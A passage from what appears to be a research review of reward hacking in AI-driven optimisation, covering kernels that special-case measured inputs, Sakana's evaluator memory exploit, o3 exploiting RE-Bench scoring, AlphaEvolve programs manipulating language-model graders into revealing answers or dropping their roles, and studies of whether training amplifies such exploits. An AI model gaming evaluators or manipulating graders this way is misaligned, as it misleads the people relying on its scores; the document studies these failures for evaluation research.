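All three models started from the same kernel on each task, so anyone who selects by score can compare their gains. The table gives the gain on the measured configurations, then the gain on the held-out one.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | 8.14 / 0.90 | 7.27 / 0.93 | 10.1 / 4.28 |
| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10 / 0.34 | 3.44 / 4.13 | 4.25 / 4.49 |
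| Table-lookup proof | 44.0 / 4.80 | 36.5 / wrong | 46.0 / 27.2 |
| Sampling | 10.6 / wrong | 10.7 / 17.6 | 7.19 / 18.6 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | 1.03 / 1.12 | 1.19 / 1.20 | 2.95 / 0.23 |

In the first four rows, the kernel with the highest measured score was a real improvement, so a kernel could be fast without neglecting the other cases. On the Fourier transform, however, GPT-5.5's kernel had by far the best score but used a fast method only for sizes it recognised and a slow direct calculation for the rest. Gallego classed at least one winner as gamed on ten tasks. The highest-scoring kernel's gain carried over on five of them, while on three that kernel was gamed and on two it was overfitted, so a high score alone was poor evidence of either a real improvement or gaming.

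The 30% rate is uncertain. If we treat the 53 wins as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 44%, but they are not fully independent because the models share tasks. All measurements come from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once. He presents the study as evidence that the failures occur and of how they work, not as a comparison of models.

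He repeated three of Opus's searches. One reproduced its real improvement. The sumcheck search again produced a kernel that was faster on the measured cases (5.3 times as fast) and slower on the held-out one (0.89 times as fast). This time Opus had rewritten the multiplication for the measured modulus and left the one for the other modulus unchanged, rather than adding a branch for *d* = 2. The search on carry-less multiplication found no faster kernel. Three repeats are few, but they suggest that the particular exploit depends more on chance than the underlying weakness does.

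Timing noise could explain some of the sixteen failures better than others. Seven of the kernels had been measured at more than twice the original speed, and no plausible timing error could make a kernel that is eight times faster look slower than the original. The other nine had been measured at less than 1.5 times the original speed. In the scientific tasks, two heat-equation kernels showed no gain on the measured sizes but ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times the original speed in the held-out timing. Gallego had also seen single held-out results shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on chip temperature and cache contents, and therefore compared kernels only within one session. A held-out speed of 0.94 or 0.97 times the original shows that a small gain has disappeared, but not that the kernel has become slower.

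The classification also involves judgement. A language model assigned the categories under fixed rules and had to cite a piece of code or a measurement for each. Gallego then reviewed the assignments. A second model, without access to the first results, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases and agreed in 18 on whether a kernel was gamed or harmless.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. The system prompts models with frozen weights to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, and improves the kernels by evolutionary search. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The original report by Lange and others at the company called the accompanying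 archive "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

Readers soon tested the kernels, and one of them discovered that the system had cheated. In a statement of 22 February, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana AI confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Sakana AI had used KernelBench, a benchmark developed by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. The lab's later *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a flaw of this kind can work. The generated kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier correct result, so the check passes. A held-out configuration would not necessarily expose such a kernel, because the same thing can happen with any input. Someone has to read the code, or run it with an evaluator that clears the memory first.

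Sakana AI's project page now presents a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). It includes examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A result near the top of the original range was therefore no evidence of a good kernel. In the abstract, Sakana AI criticises existing benchmarks for "exploitable loopholes" and too little variety in their test conditions. The paper introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels in more varied situations. It covers both the forward pass and the backward pass, a calculation needed to train a neural network.

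*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers started with the fastest kernel marked as correct and had an automatic reviewer read its code. If the reviewer classed the kernel as gaming, or found that it only called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest. They did not run the kernels and relied on the speed-ups that Sakana AI had reported. Their filter could remove an exploit that is visible in the code, but not one like Opus's carry-less multiplication.

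More recent evaluators have fixed some of the weaknesses in timing. *RealisticTritonBench* runs the timer and the accuracy test in processes that the kernel can't reach. Zhang and colleagues look for work that a program has moved into its set-up or shutdown phases, outside the timed part. They also check whether a kernel stays general after a change of algorithm, by which they mean that it still computes correct results. The sumcheck kernel meets that standard because it computes correct results for *d* = 3, though slowly.

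### TriMul on GPUs that the run never timed

Unlike the systems of Gallego and Sakana AI, TTT-Discover updates the model's weights during the search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained it on TriMul using timings only from H100 GPUs, then timed its kernels on three other types of GPU. Times are in microseconds.

| GPU | Best human | Best-of-N | TTT-Discover | Time saved against best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
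| NVIDIA H100 (used in training) | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 | 15% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 | 51% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,038.9 | 3,254.9 | 914.2 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 4,902.0 | 1,555.7 | 38% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that they improved on the best human kernel by more than 15% on every GPU, but their figures for the B200 show a 12% improvement.

The A100 result is good evidence against some kinds of exploit. During training, the kernels ran on machines of the cloud provider Modal. The final A100 and H100 times come from the competition's official leaderboard. A kernel that relied on a quirk of the training machines, or of the H100 itself, would probably have lost its advantage there. (A fault on the organisers' server prevented official submissions for the other two GPUs, so the researchers timed those kernels themselves, ten times each, with the same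 software.)

But changing the GPU did not change the task. The reward follows the leaderboard's rules, so the same input sizes count in both places. A kernel with a fast branch for exactly those sizes would also be fast on an A100, as would one that saves time by being as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, or one that exploits a flaw in code both evaluators share. Gallego's held-out configurations instead change the parameters and keep the hardware the same.

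The code itself is a better reason to expect the speedup to hold on other GPUs and input sizes. TriMul spends much of its time moving data to and from memory between simple operations. The winning kernels combine many of these operations to reduce memory traffic, which helps on any GPU and at most sizes. They also use the GPU maker's own library for the large matrix multiplications. The competition's organisers, who reviewed the solution, also attributed its speed to these choices. Nobody has published timings on other input sizes to confirm that the speedup holds.

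The size of the A100 lead should also be treated with some caution, because human competitors may have put less work into that GPU. Each GPU has its own leaderboard with its own human entries. The best human time on the A100 is 3.3 times the best on the H100, while for TTT-Discover the ratio is only 1.9. Even on the H100, the lead is over one exceptional entry, since the second-best human kernel took 2,368 microseconds.

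The task in a second competition was MLA-Decode, an operation from the DeepSeek language models, and the target GPU was the MI300X. The researchers could not get enough MI300Xs, so they trained with timings from NVIDIA's H200 instead. On each of three MI300X machines, the best TTT-Discover kernel was slower on average than the best human one, but by at most about 1%, which was within the measurement error. The evidence of successful transfer therefore comes from a single task. The MLA-Decode result doesn't show that a gain failed to transfer, because the kernels may not have beaten the human entries on the H200 either.

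### A second measurement on an H100

Ma and colleagues timed TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel again to compare it with their own method. They followed the competition's protocol, used its software and alternated between all the kernels on one H100. They measured 1,290.6 microseconds, 11% more than the leaderboard's 1,161.2, and did not explain the difference.

Choosing a kernel because its timing was luckily fast is an unlikely cause, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose theirs using their own timings before the leaderboard timed it. The leaderboard's figure therefore contains little bias from that choice, unless they submitted many times.

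The two GPUs may have differed. In the MLA-Decode competition, the best human kernel took between 1,654 and 1,689 microseconds on the three MI300X machines, a range of 2%. Two H100s can also differ in cooling or power supply, although 11% would be a large gap for these differences alone to cause.

Software is another possible explanation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* notes that different versions of PyTorch, CUDA and NVIDIA's libraries can change which library routines run and how fast they are. This could affect the TriMul kernel, which uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for its heaviest calculation. Ma and colleagues used the competition's software, but that software may have changed since the original submission.

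The order of the runs could also affect the measured times, because when kernels take turns, each one starts with a cache that another has filled and on a chip that another has heated. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own evaluator gave yet another figure, 1,203 microseconds, for the best kernel in their comparison of variants, though this may not be the same kernel.

None of this suggests an exploit. A kernel that returned stored results or hid its work from the timer would more likely have become several times slower, or failed, once an evaluator caught it. But a discrepancy of 11% is large enough to change a ranking. In the same alternating runs, a kernel from another search system, SimpleTES, took 1,183.0 microseconds. It was faster than TTT-Discover's kernel under equal conditions, but would appear slower if compared with the leaderboard time of 1,161.2 microseconds.

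The lead over the best human kernel is uncertain for the same reason. Comparing the new time of 1,290.6 with the human record of 1,371.1 reduces the time saved from 15% to 6%. But the human record comes from the original leaderboard, and Ma and colleagues did not measure that kernel again. If the human kernel also runs 11% slower on their machine, the lead is as large as before.

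## Scoring on data, simulators and automated graders

Users want fast kernels, so a kernel's running time is close to the intended goal even when it is hard to measure. Other problems have no such direct measure. Nobody can look up the true activity of a gene in a cell, and testing thousands of scheduling programs on rented cloud servers would cost too much. The score then has to come from a statistic, a simulation or a language model's judgement, and a search can exploit the difference between that substitute and the goal.

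### A score that covers part of the goal

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover, their weight-updating method, on a benchmark for denoising single-cell RNA sequencing data. This sequencing counts the RNA molecules of each gene in each cell but misses many of them, so the benchmark scores the cleaned data against molecules held back from the same dataset.

The evaluator compares the cleaned values with the held-back counts in two ways. For the mean squared error, it rescales every cell to the same total, takes logarithms and averages the squared differences. The Poisson loss measures how poorly the cleaned values predict the counts, using the standard probability distribution for random counts. Lower scores are better on both measures.

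The squared error stays the same if a program doubles all its values for one cell, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. The Poisson loss does change. For a gene with a true average count of μ, a prediction of λ has an expected loss of λ − μ ln λ, apart from a constant, so doubling a correct prediction adds μ(1 − ln 2), or about 0.31μ.

Variants of MAGIC, a widely used method that smooths each cell's data using similar cells, show how far the two metrics can diverge. The standard version normalises the data before smoothing, and a "reversed" version normalises it afterwards. The table gives results for blood cells first, then mouse lung cells. The score is the average of the two metrics after the benchmark converts both to a common scale where higher is better.

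| Method | Squared error | Poisson loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, standard | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.40 |
| MAGIC, reversed | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Best-of-N | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| OpenEvolve (frozen model) | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.71 / 0.73 |

The two MAGIC versions have the same squared error, but the standard one has three to four times the Poisson loss. A reward based on squared error alone would score them equally, and a run could end up with a much worse Poisson loss for a tiny reduction in squared error.

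Yuksekgonul and colleagues prevented this by adding a constraint to the squared-error reward. A program gets zero if its converted Poisson score is below 0.97, about the level of the better MAGIC version. The standard version reaches only about 0.55. The benchmark's combined score would have been a less strict reward, because a program could have made up for a worse Poisson loss with a lower squared error.

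As one would expect from this reward, TTT-Discover's Poisson loss equals that of the better MAGIC version to two decimals, while its squared error is about a fifth lower. TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two held-out datasets, against MAGIC's 0.64, after receiving feedback only on a third dataset, of pancreas cells. The held-out check uses the same metrics as the training run, so it cannot reveal a defect in them. OpenEvolve, which searched with the same model but left its weights unchanged, achieved most of the same improvement over MAGIC.

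People did some of the targeting of the metrics themselves, by advising the model in the prompt to push predicted values below 1 towards zero because such values strongly affect the Poisson loss. That may improve the score, but it could also erase weakly active genes from the predictions.

Averages can hide other kinds of damage. Suppose a rare cell type makes up 1% of the cells and starts with the same error as the rest. If a new method triples the error for that type and cuts it by 20% for all others, the overall error still falls by about 18%. A biologist looking for the rare type would be better off with the old method. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that benchmark metrics "do not guarantee biological validity for downstream tasks".

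### Programs that can reach the evaluator

In the frozen-model searches that *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* reported in October 2026, some CloudCast programs used the evaluator's own functions to choose among candidates. These programs plan how to move data between cloud providers cheaply. The evaluator adds transfer fees and machine rental to get a total cost in dollars, and the score is 1/(1 + cost).

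Real solutions stopped improving at about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. The researchers' cut-off of 0.015 excluded any program with a cost below about $66.

This cut-off would discard a real breakthrough that reduced the cost by more than a third, and it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012, which would look like a legitimate program that reduces it by 17%. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, but some may have scored less.

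A real breakthrough of that size may even be possible. If the programs used the scoring functions only to compare candidates, the plans they chose were cheap by the evaluator's calculation. Plans that cost less than $66 would then exist, and an algorithm with a good cost estimate of its own might find them without using the scoring functions. A score above the cut-off is therefore a good reason to read the program, but doesn't by itself justify deleting it.

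The researchers also applied the cut-off only after the runs. Their simpler search systems keep the 15 best programs and build new ones from them, so deleting an exploit afterwards does not show what the search would have found without it.

Programs can cheat without changing the scoring code if they can access the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, described several cases in November 2025. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix software bugs, agents searched the project's version history for information about later versions. NIST counts such solutions as cheating because they violate the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that.

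METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, made an early measurement of how often a model takes such opportunities. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Exploits occurred in about 30% of runs across RE-Bench as a whole, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, another set of tasks.

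One possible reason is that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR notes that this makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. But RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and the software connecting the model to the task was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the code. The weights of o3 did not change during these runs.

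In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the test on an RE-Bench task in which the model has to speed up a training script. The model exploited the scoring in all 10 runs. Explicitly telling it that it had to train a model and could not copy a reference model made no difference. Adding one sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced exploits to 3 in 10 runs.

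A drop that large would rarely happen by chance. But with only ten runs, the true rate after the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The participant called the warning "effective but brittle".

Rules in a prompt are weak protection against reward exploitation. TTT-Discover's denoising prompt forbids programs from using files or the network, but if nothing enforces such a rule, training reinforces rollouts that break it and score higher. Isolating the evaluator from the program is more reliable because it does not depend on the model following the rules.

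### Language models as graders

The BlueDot participant used a language model to decide which runs contained exploits. In some evaluators, a language model influences the reward itself, so a program can raise its score by misleading that model.

Georgiev and colleagues tried this with AlphaEvolve, which searches with a frozen model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units of play money for each correct guess. It paid 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point and 10 to question a language model that knew the function. Evaluating one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of questions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model to answer them.

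This model had instructions never to reveal the function. AlphaEvolve's programs eventually phrased questions in ways that sometimes made the model repeat the formula in its reply. After that, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they got it to do so.

The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This limited each answer to at most one bit of information, whereas a free reply could contain a whole formula. The restriction did not make the cheap model more accurate, and its answers were often wrong, especially about complex functions. The final program did better than programs that could not question a language model, but it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

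In a second experiment, mistakes by the language models playing the guards in a logic puzzle lowered the score of a correct solution. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind a particular door. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and the program being scored may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the three guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, and the program's score was its average winnings. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

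Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules. It won only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards could not reliably answer its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs tried to manipulate the guards instead of relying on logic. The last one won the full $110 by telling the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully.

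If the guards had kept to their rules, the logical strategy would have ranked above the manipulative one. It would always have won $110, while the manipulative strategy would sometimes have failed because the liar would still lie. There was a warning sign before any exploit appeared, because a solution that should have earned $110 was earning $83. The evaluator was scoring it $27 too low, and an exploit could gain that difference.

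A language model also failed as a judge in training that updated an agent's weights, though that training covered many tasks rather than a single problem. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone environment. A verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. Details such as which email is being answered must match exactly, and the actions must come in an acceptable order. A language model judges only the parts that can vary, such as the text of a message.

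The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the reference solution contains a single action, the message that gives the user the answer. The exact checks could verify little in these tasks, so the result depended mostly on the language model judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with strings of increasingly complex code that contained no meaningful information, and the judge accepted them. Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to all tasks and report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further ones in later experiments.

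They also compared the verifier's decisions with human labels on 450 attempts. As a baseline, they gave the same language model all of the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and let it decide alone.

| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

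These figures imply that the language model alone accepted about a third of the failed attempts, while the full verifier accepted about one in 200. When Froger and colleagues put two other language models into the verifier, 98% of the attempts it accepted were still correct. The exact checks therefore seem to matter more than the choice of language model.

Even an error rate of one in 200 would be a problem in a long run on one hard task. At that rate, if all 25,600 rollouts failed, the verifier would still accept about 130 of them. The actual number could be much higher, because a policy trained against the verifier can learn to produce the failures that it accepts. The 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, none of which had trained against the verifier.

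TTT-Discover has so far worked only with evaluators that compute a continuous score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose future work on problems without a verifiable answer, and evaluators for those problems may well have to use language models.

### Private tests in programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds competitions on optimisation problems that nobody expects to solve perfectly. In one, programs draw a fishing net on a map to enclose as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. In another, they schedule upgrades for machines that produce either apples or other machines. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on both problems after the contests ended.

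During the run, the reward was the score on local test cases, which the researchers made with the contest's public generator. A program that gave invalid output or ran for more than two seconds got zero. The official score came from AtCoder's platform, which ran the submitted programs on private test cases.

This arrangement avoids the weaknesses described above. The contest's goal is the score itself, so the metric leaves nothing out. A program that memorised the local cases or found a flaw specific to the local evaluator would lose its advantage on the official platform. No language model takes part in the scoring.

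| Program | Fishing contest | Production contest |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 566,997 | 847,674,723 |
| ALE-Agent (frozen models) | 550,647 | 848,373,282 |
| ShinkaEvolve (frozen models) | 558,026 | – |
| Best-of-N | 554,171 | 772,429,752 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover's programs would have won both contests. In the fishing contest, the run started from an ALE-Agent program that would have placed fifth, while in the production contest it started from scratch. The official scores show that the programs work on cases that were not used in the run. But these cases follow the same published rules as the local ones, so a company with a different kind of data would need its own held-out check.

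The program's lead in the fishing contest is too small to show that it is better than the best human program. It led by 65 points over 150 test cases, less than half a point per case, when the average score per case was about 3,780. If the difference between the two programs' scores had a standard deviation of 50 points per case, the total difference would have a standard deviation of about 600 points, and another set of 150 cases could easily reverse the order.

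The lead over the best human is clearer in the production contest. The score there is logarithmic, and the lead corresponds to about 3.5% more apples in a typical case. The lead over ALE-Agent, which searched with frozen models, is only about 0.2%.

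## Whether updating the weights adds to the exploitation

Training reinforces an exploit like any other high-scoring solution, which suggests that updating the weights should produce more exploits than searching with a frozen model. Very few studies test this directly. Researchers usually compare the two methods by score, and a higher score can come from better solutions or from more exploitation.

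### Weight-updating runs that nobody searched for exploits

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe no exploit in the main text of their paper on TTT-Discover, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Each run produces 25,600 rollouts, and the outside experts reviewed only the solutions that the researchers selected. An exploit could have spread for ten steps before a better legitimate solution replaced it, and the published results would not show it.

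Wang and colleagues ran ThetaEvolve with and without training, using two models on four open mathematical problems. The runs with training consistently did better. But a correct evaluator for a mathematical construction leaves little to exploit, so these runs mainly show that training leads to better solutions when the score is accurate.

HarnessTTT, from October 2026, keeps the solver frozen and trains a second model, the proposer, to write harnesses. A harness consists of the solver's instructions, written procedures, tools and settings. The proposer writes 32 harnesses in each of 20 rounds. With each harness, the solver starts from the best program so far and can call the evaluator up to 20 times. The proposer's reward depends on how much the solver improves on that program, relative to the remaining gap to a published reference score.

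This gives the proposer a new way to exploit the evaluator. It could write a tool that reads the evaluator's code or the correct answers and passes them to the solver, and training would reinforce this because the score would rise. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues validate every generated tool. The tools have no access to the evaluator's code, the answers or the network, and each must pass a code inspection and an isolated test run. Another check rejects any proposal that contains the reference score.

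These checks restrict the tools but don't establish that the solver's program gets its score legitimately, so an exploit inside that program could still earn the proposer a reward. Ma and colleagues have not yet released the isolation software or the checks, so outsiders can't test them.

Ma and colleagues "quarantined" two of the fourteen tasks without saying what they suspected. They publish the scores for both, but also report that without these tasks, HarnessTTT matches or beats the best reported system on seven tasks instead of nine.

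One of the two tasks, LLM-SQL, is to order a table's rows and columns so that a language model can reuse as much earlier computation as possible. The score was 0.7415 with a model of 9 billion parameters and 0.9676 with one of 27 billion. No other system had scored above 0.7985. On ten of the twelve other tasks in the comparison, the larger model changed the result by less than 3%. A program could produce such a jump by finding a much better ordering, or by altering the table's contents so that the rows look more alike. Comparing the table before and after would show which happened. The other task, Txn, is to schedule database transactions. Its score rose only from 4,255 to 4,370, and another system had already reached 4,762, so an implausible score cannot explain why Ma and colleagues set both tasks aside.

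The LLM-SQL jump must have come from the harness or from something else that the search carried over from the earlier run, not from the solver. When Ma and colleagues replaced the solver with GPT-5.5, it scored 0.9672 with the harness from the 27-billion-parameter run and only 0.7375 with the harness from the smaller model's run. Even if the jump was an exploit, training may not have produced it, because there is no run of the larger model with an untrained proposer to compare with. With the smaller model, revising the harness without training reached 0.7267, close to the 0.7415 with training.

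Ma and colleagues also compared three ways of using the reward, at equal numbers of rollouts, on the minimum overlap problem and the second autocorrelation inequality. After 128 rollouts, training the proposer had reached normalised scores of 1.00 and 0.90 on the two problems, and revising the harness without training had reached 0.34 and 0.41. Training the solver itself, in a scaled-down imitation of TTT-Discover, scored lowest on both. Updating weights therefore does not always optimise the score more effectively, at least in short runs, and there is no reason to expect more exploits from a method that optimises it less effectively.

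### Loopholes in social rules

The most direct comparison comes from simulated regulations. Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 environments for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). In each one, a model reads a set of rules and a scoring scheme, then writes a plan meant to score well. It is not prompted to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules and computes the score. Each environment has its own training run of 10 steps with 6 rollouts each, so each run updates the weights on a single problem.

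In 32 of the environments, Liu and colleagues took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its known loopholes. They counted how many of those loopholes the model found again. In an environment about airline tickets, the trained model's plan included hidden-city ticketing, where a traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also advised carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts away from such bookings. This single plan matched nine of the ten removed amendments.

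After each step, the system turned every successful loophole into a rule and added it to the prompt. Iterative prompting used the same growing list of rules but kept the weights frozen. Best-of-N ran all 60 rollouts at once without feedback, and an evolutionary search combined and altered earlier plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The 20 synthetic environments contain planted loopholes, and the 20 fictional ones place the same loopholes in invented worlds.

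| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (frozen) | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting (frozen) | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search (frozen) | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (weights updated) | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

On the real regulations, training found the most loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one, compared with 79% to 84% for the frozen methods. Iterative prompting is the fairest comparison because it differs from training mainly in that it doesn't update the weights. Training found more than iterative prompting in all three groups, but the margin shrinks from 18 points to 5 and then to 1. In the fictional environments, best-of-N beat training by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that continued exploration helps more on real regulations because they contain several interacting loopholes,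 while a planted loophole leaves little to find once the model has discovered it.

The results are limited evidence about ordinary single-problem runs, because the percentages measure how many different loopholes a method finds, and the added rules force the model to keep looking for new ones. In a run like TTT-Discover, nobody closes an exploit after its first success, so the policy can repeat it. Sixty rollouts are also very few. A language model matched strategies to amendments, although it agreed with human judgement on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

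Liu and colleagues also tried to keep the model from finding loopholes during training in three of the environments. Without any defense, the model found 70% of the loopholes. With a KL penalty, it found between 67% and 73%, depending on the penalty's strength, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the penalty was far too weak to cancel an exploit's advantage. Sampling less randomly helped most, lowering the share to 57%, but it also reduces the variety needed to search for legitimate solutions.

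### Amplified or inherited

Most research on reward exploitation during training concerns policies that learn from many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts in this research. In the first, a trained model inherits its exploits from the base model. Plesner and colleagues, for example, found that evaluator noise of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point, and a study by Zhang suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the base model already wrote. In the second, training amplifies exploits. Khalifa and colleagues found that a trace of contaminated data in earlier training was enough to start this amplification.

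Theory favours inheritance when the evaluator only accepts or rejects. If training maximises the average reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy satisfies

π*(exploit) / π*(honest) = π₀(exploit) / π₀(honest) · exp((R_exploit − R_honest) / β),

where π₀ is the original policy. An accepted exploit and an accepted honest solution earn the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and their proportions don't change.

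This argument fails for a run with a continuous reward, because the exploits that matter there are those that outscore honest solutions. In the earlier example, the exploit scored 3.0 and the honest improvement 1.1. With β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the exploit relative to the honest improvement by e^19, or about 180 million. A run of 50 steps won't get that far, and TTT-Discover maximises a different objective, but training still shifts probability towards the exploit.

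Li and colleagues tested the accept-or-reject case with a tiny network that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the evaluator accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs, and a higher learning rate increased it sharply.

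The reason is that the problems share weights, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. To remove this effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, which amounts to 64 separate single-problem runs. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made no difference. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, its odds relative to the correct answer ended about 2.7 times as high with separate copies as with a shared network. A single-problem run has no other problems to make the wrong answer less likely.

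Even so, the separate copies usually ended with fewer wrong answers than they started with. When two responses earn the same reward, training favours the one that is already more common. For a simple policy with a separate parameter for each response, the odds between them change at the rate

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the share of all responses that the evaluator accepts. The correct answer was the more common of the two on most problems, so it usually won. (At the highest learning rates the wrong answers gained instead.)

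Training to beat a record starts from a worse position. Suppose the policy beats the record with a legitimate solution once in 25,600 rollouts and with an exploit once in 10,000. The exploit accounts for 72% of record-beating solutions before training begins, and training would tend to increase that share even if the exploit scored no higher than the legitimate solutions.

Moya and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point in small simulations from September 2026, which again used an evaluator that accepts or rejects. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, training improved both the reward and true correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In their analysis, which also covers training on a single problem, the share of wrong answers grows if the training signal favours them over correct ones, and the larger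 this share already is, the more it contributes to that signal.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This is a large amplification, though they had deliberately taught the model both correct and wrong answers beforehand.

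Without such preparation, training can increase the amount of exploitation and leave its form unchanged. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the grader's newly given credits three stronger models unanimously rejected.

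| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. In about a third of them, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of the criterion. The proportions of the different errors barely changed during training or between graders. The model exploited the same weaknesses throughout training but did so more often as it went on, so both accounts are partly right here. For a single-problem run, this suggests that the exploits in a sample of the untrained model's answers are a useful first list of what training may amplify. The list would be incomplete, because a sample can easily miss rare exploits.

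Training does not increase the exploitation of every evaluator flaw. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues used deliberately flawed evaluators to train a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which of ten features had determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

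One evaluator checked whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite more features, in one case eight when three would have done. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test in ten further training runs with varied models and settings. The flawed evaluator did harm in all ten, clearly in seven, but the size of the effect varied.

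Another evaluator checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Almost every rollout soon earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect, and the true score drifted only to 0.714. Training amplifies a flaw only if some rollouts in a group gain more from it than others, and the same would be true in a single-problem run.

All of these studies compare a policy before and after training on many examples. They show that exploitation can grow during training, but a search using a frozen model and the same flawed evaluator might also have selected more exploits as it continued. The studies also measure averages, while in a single-problem run one exploit is enough to get the top score.

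### Whether a single problem teaches general reward-seeking

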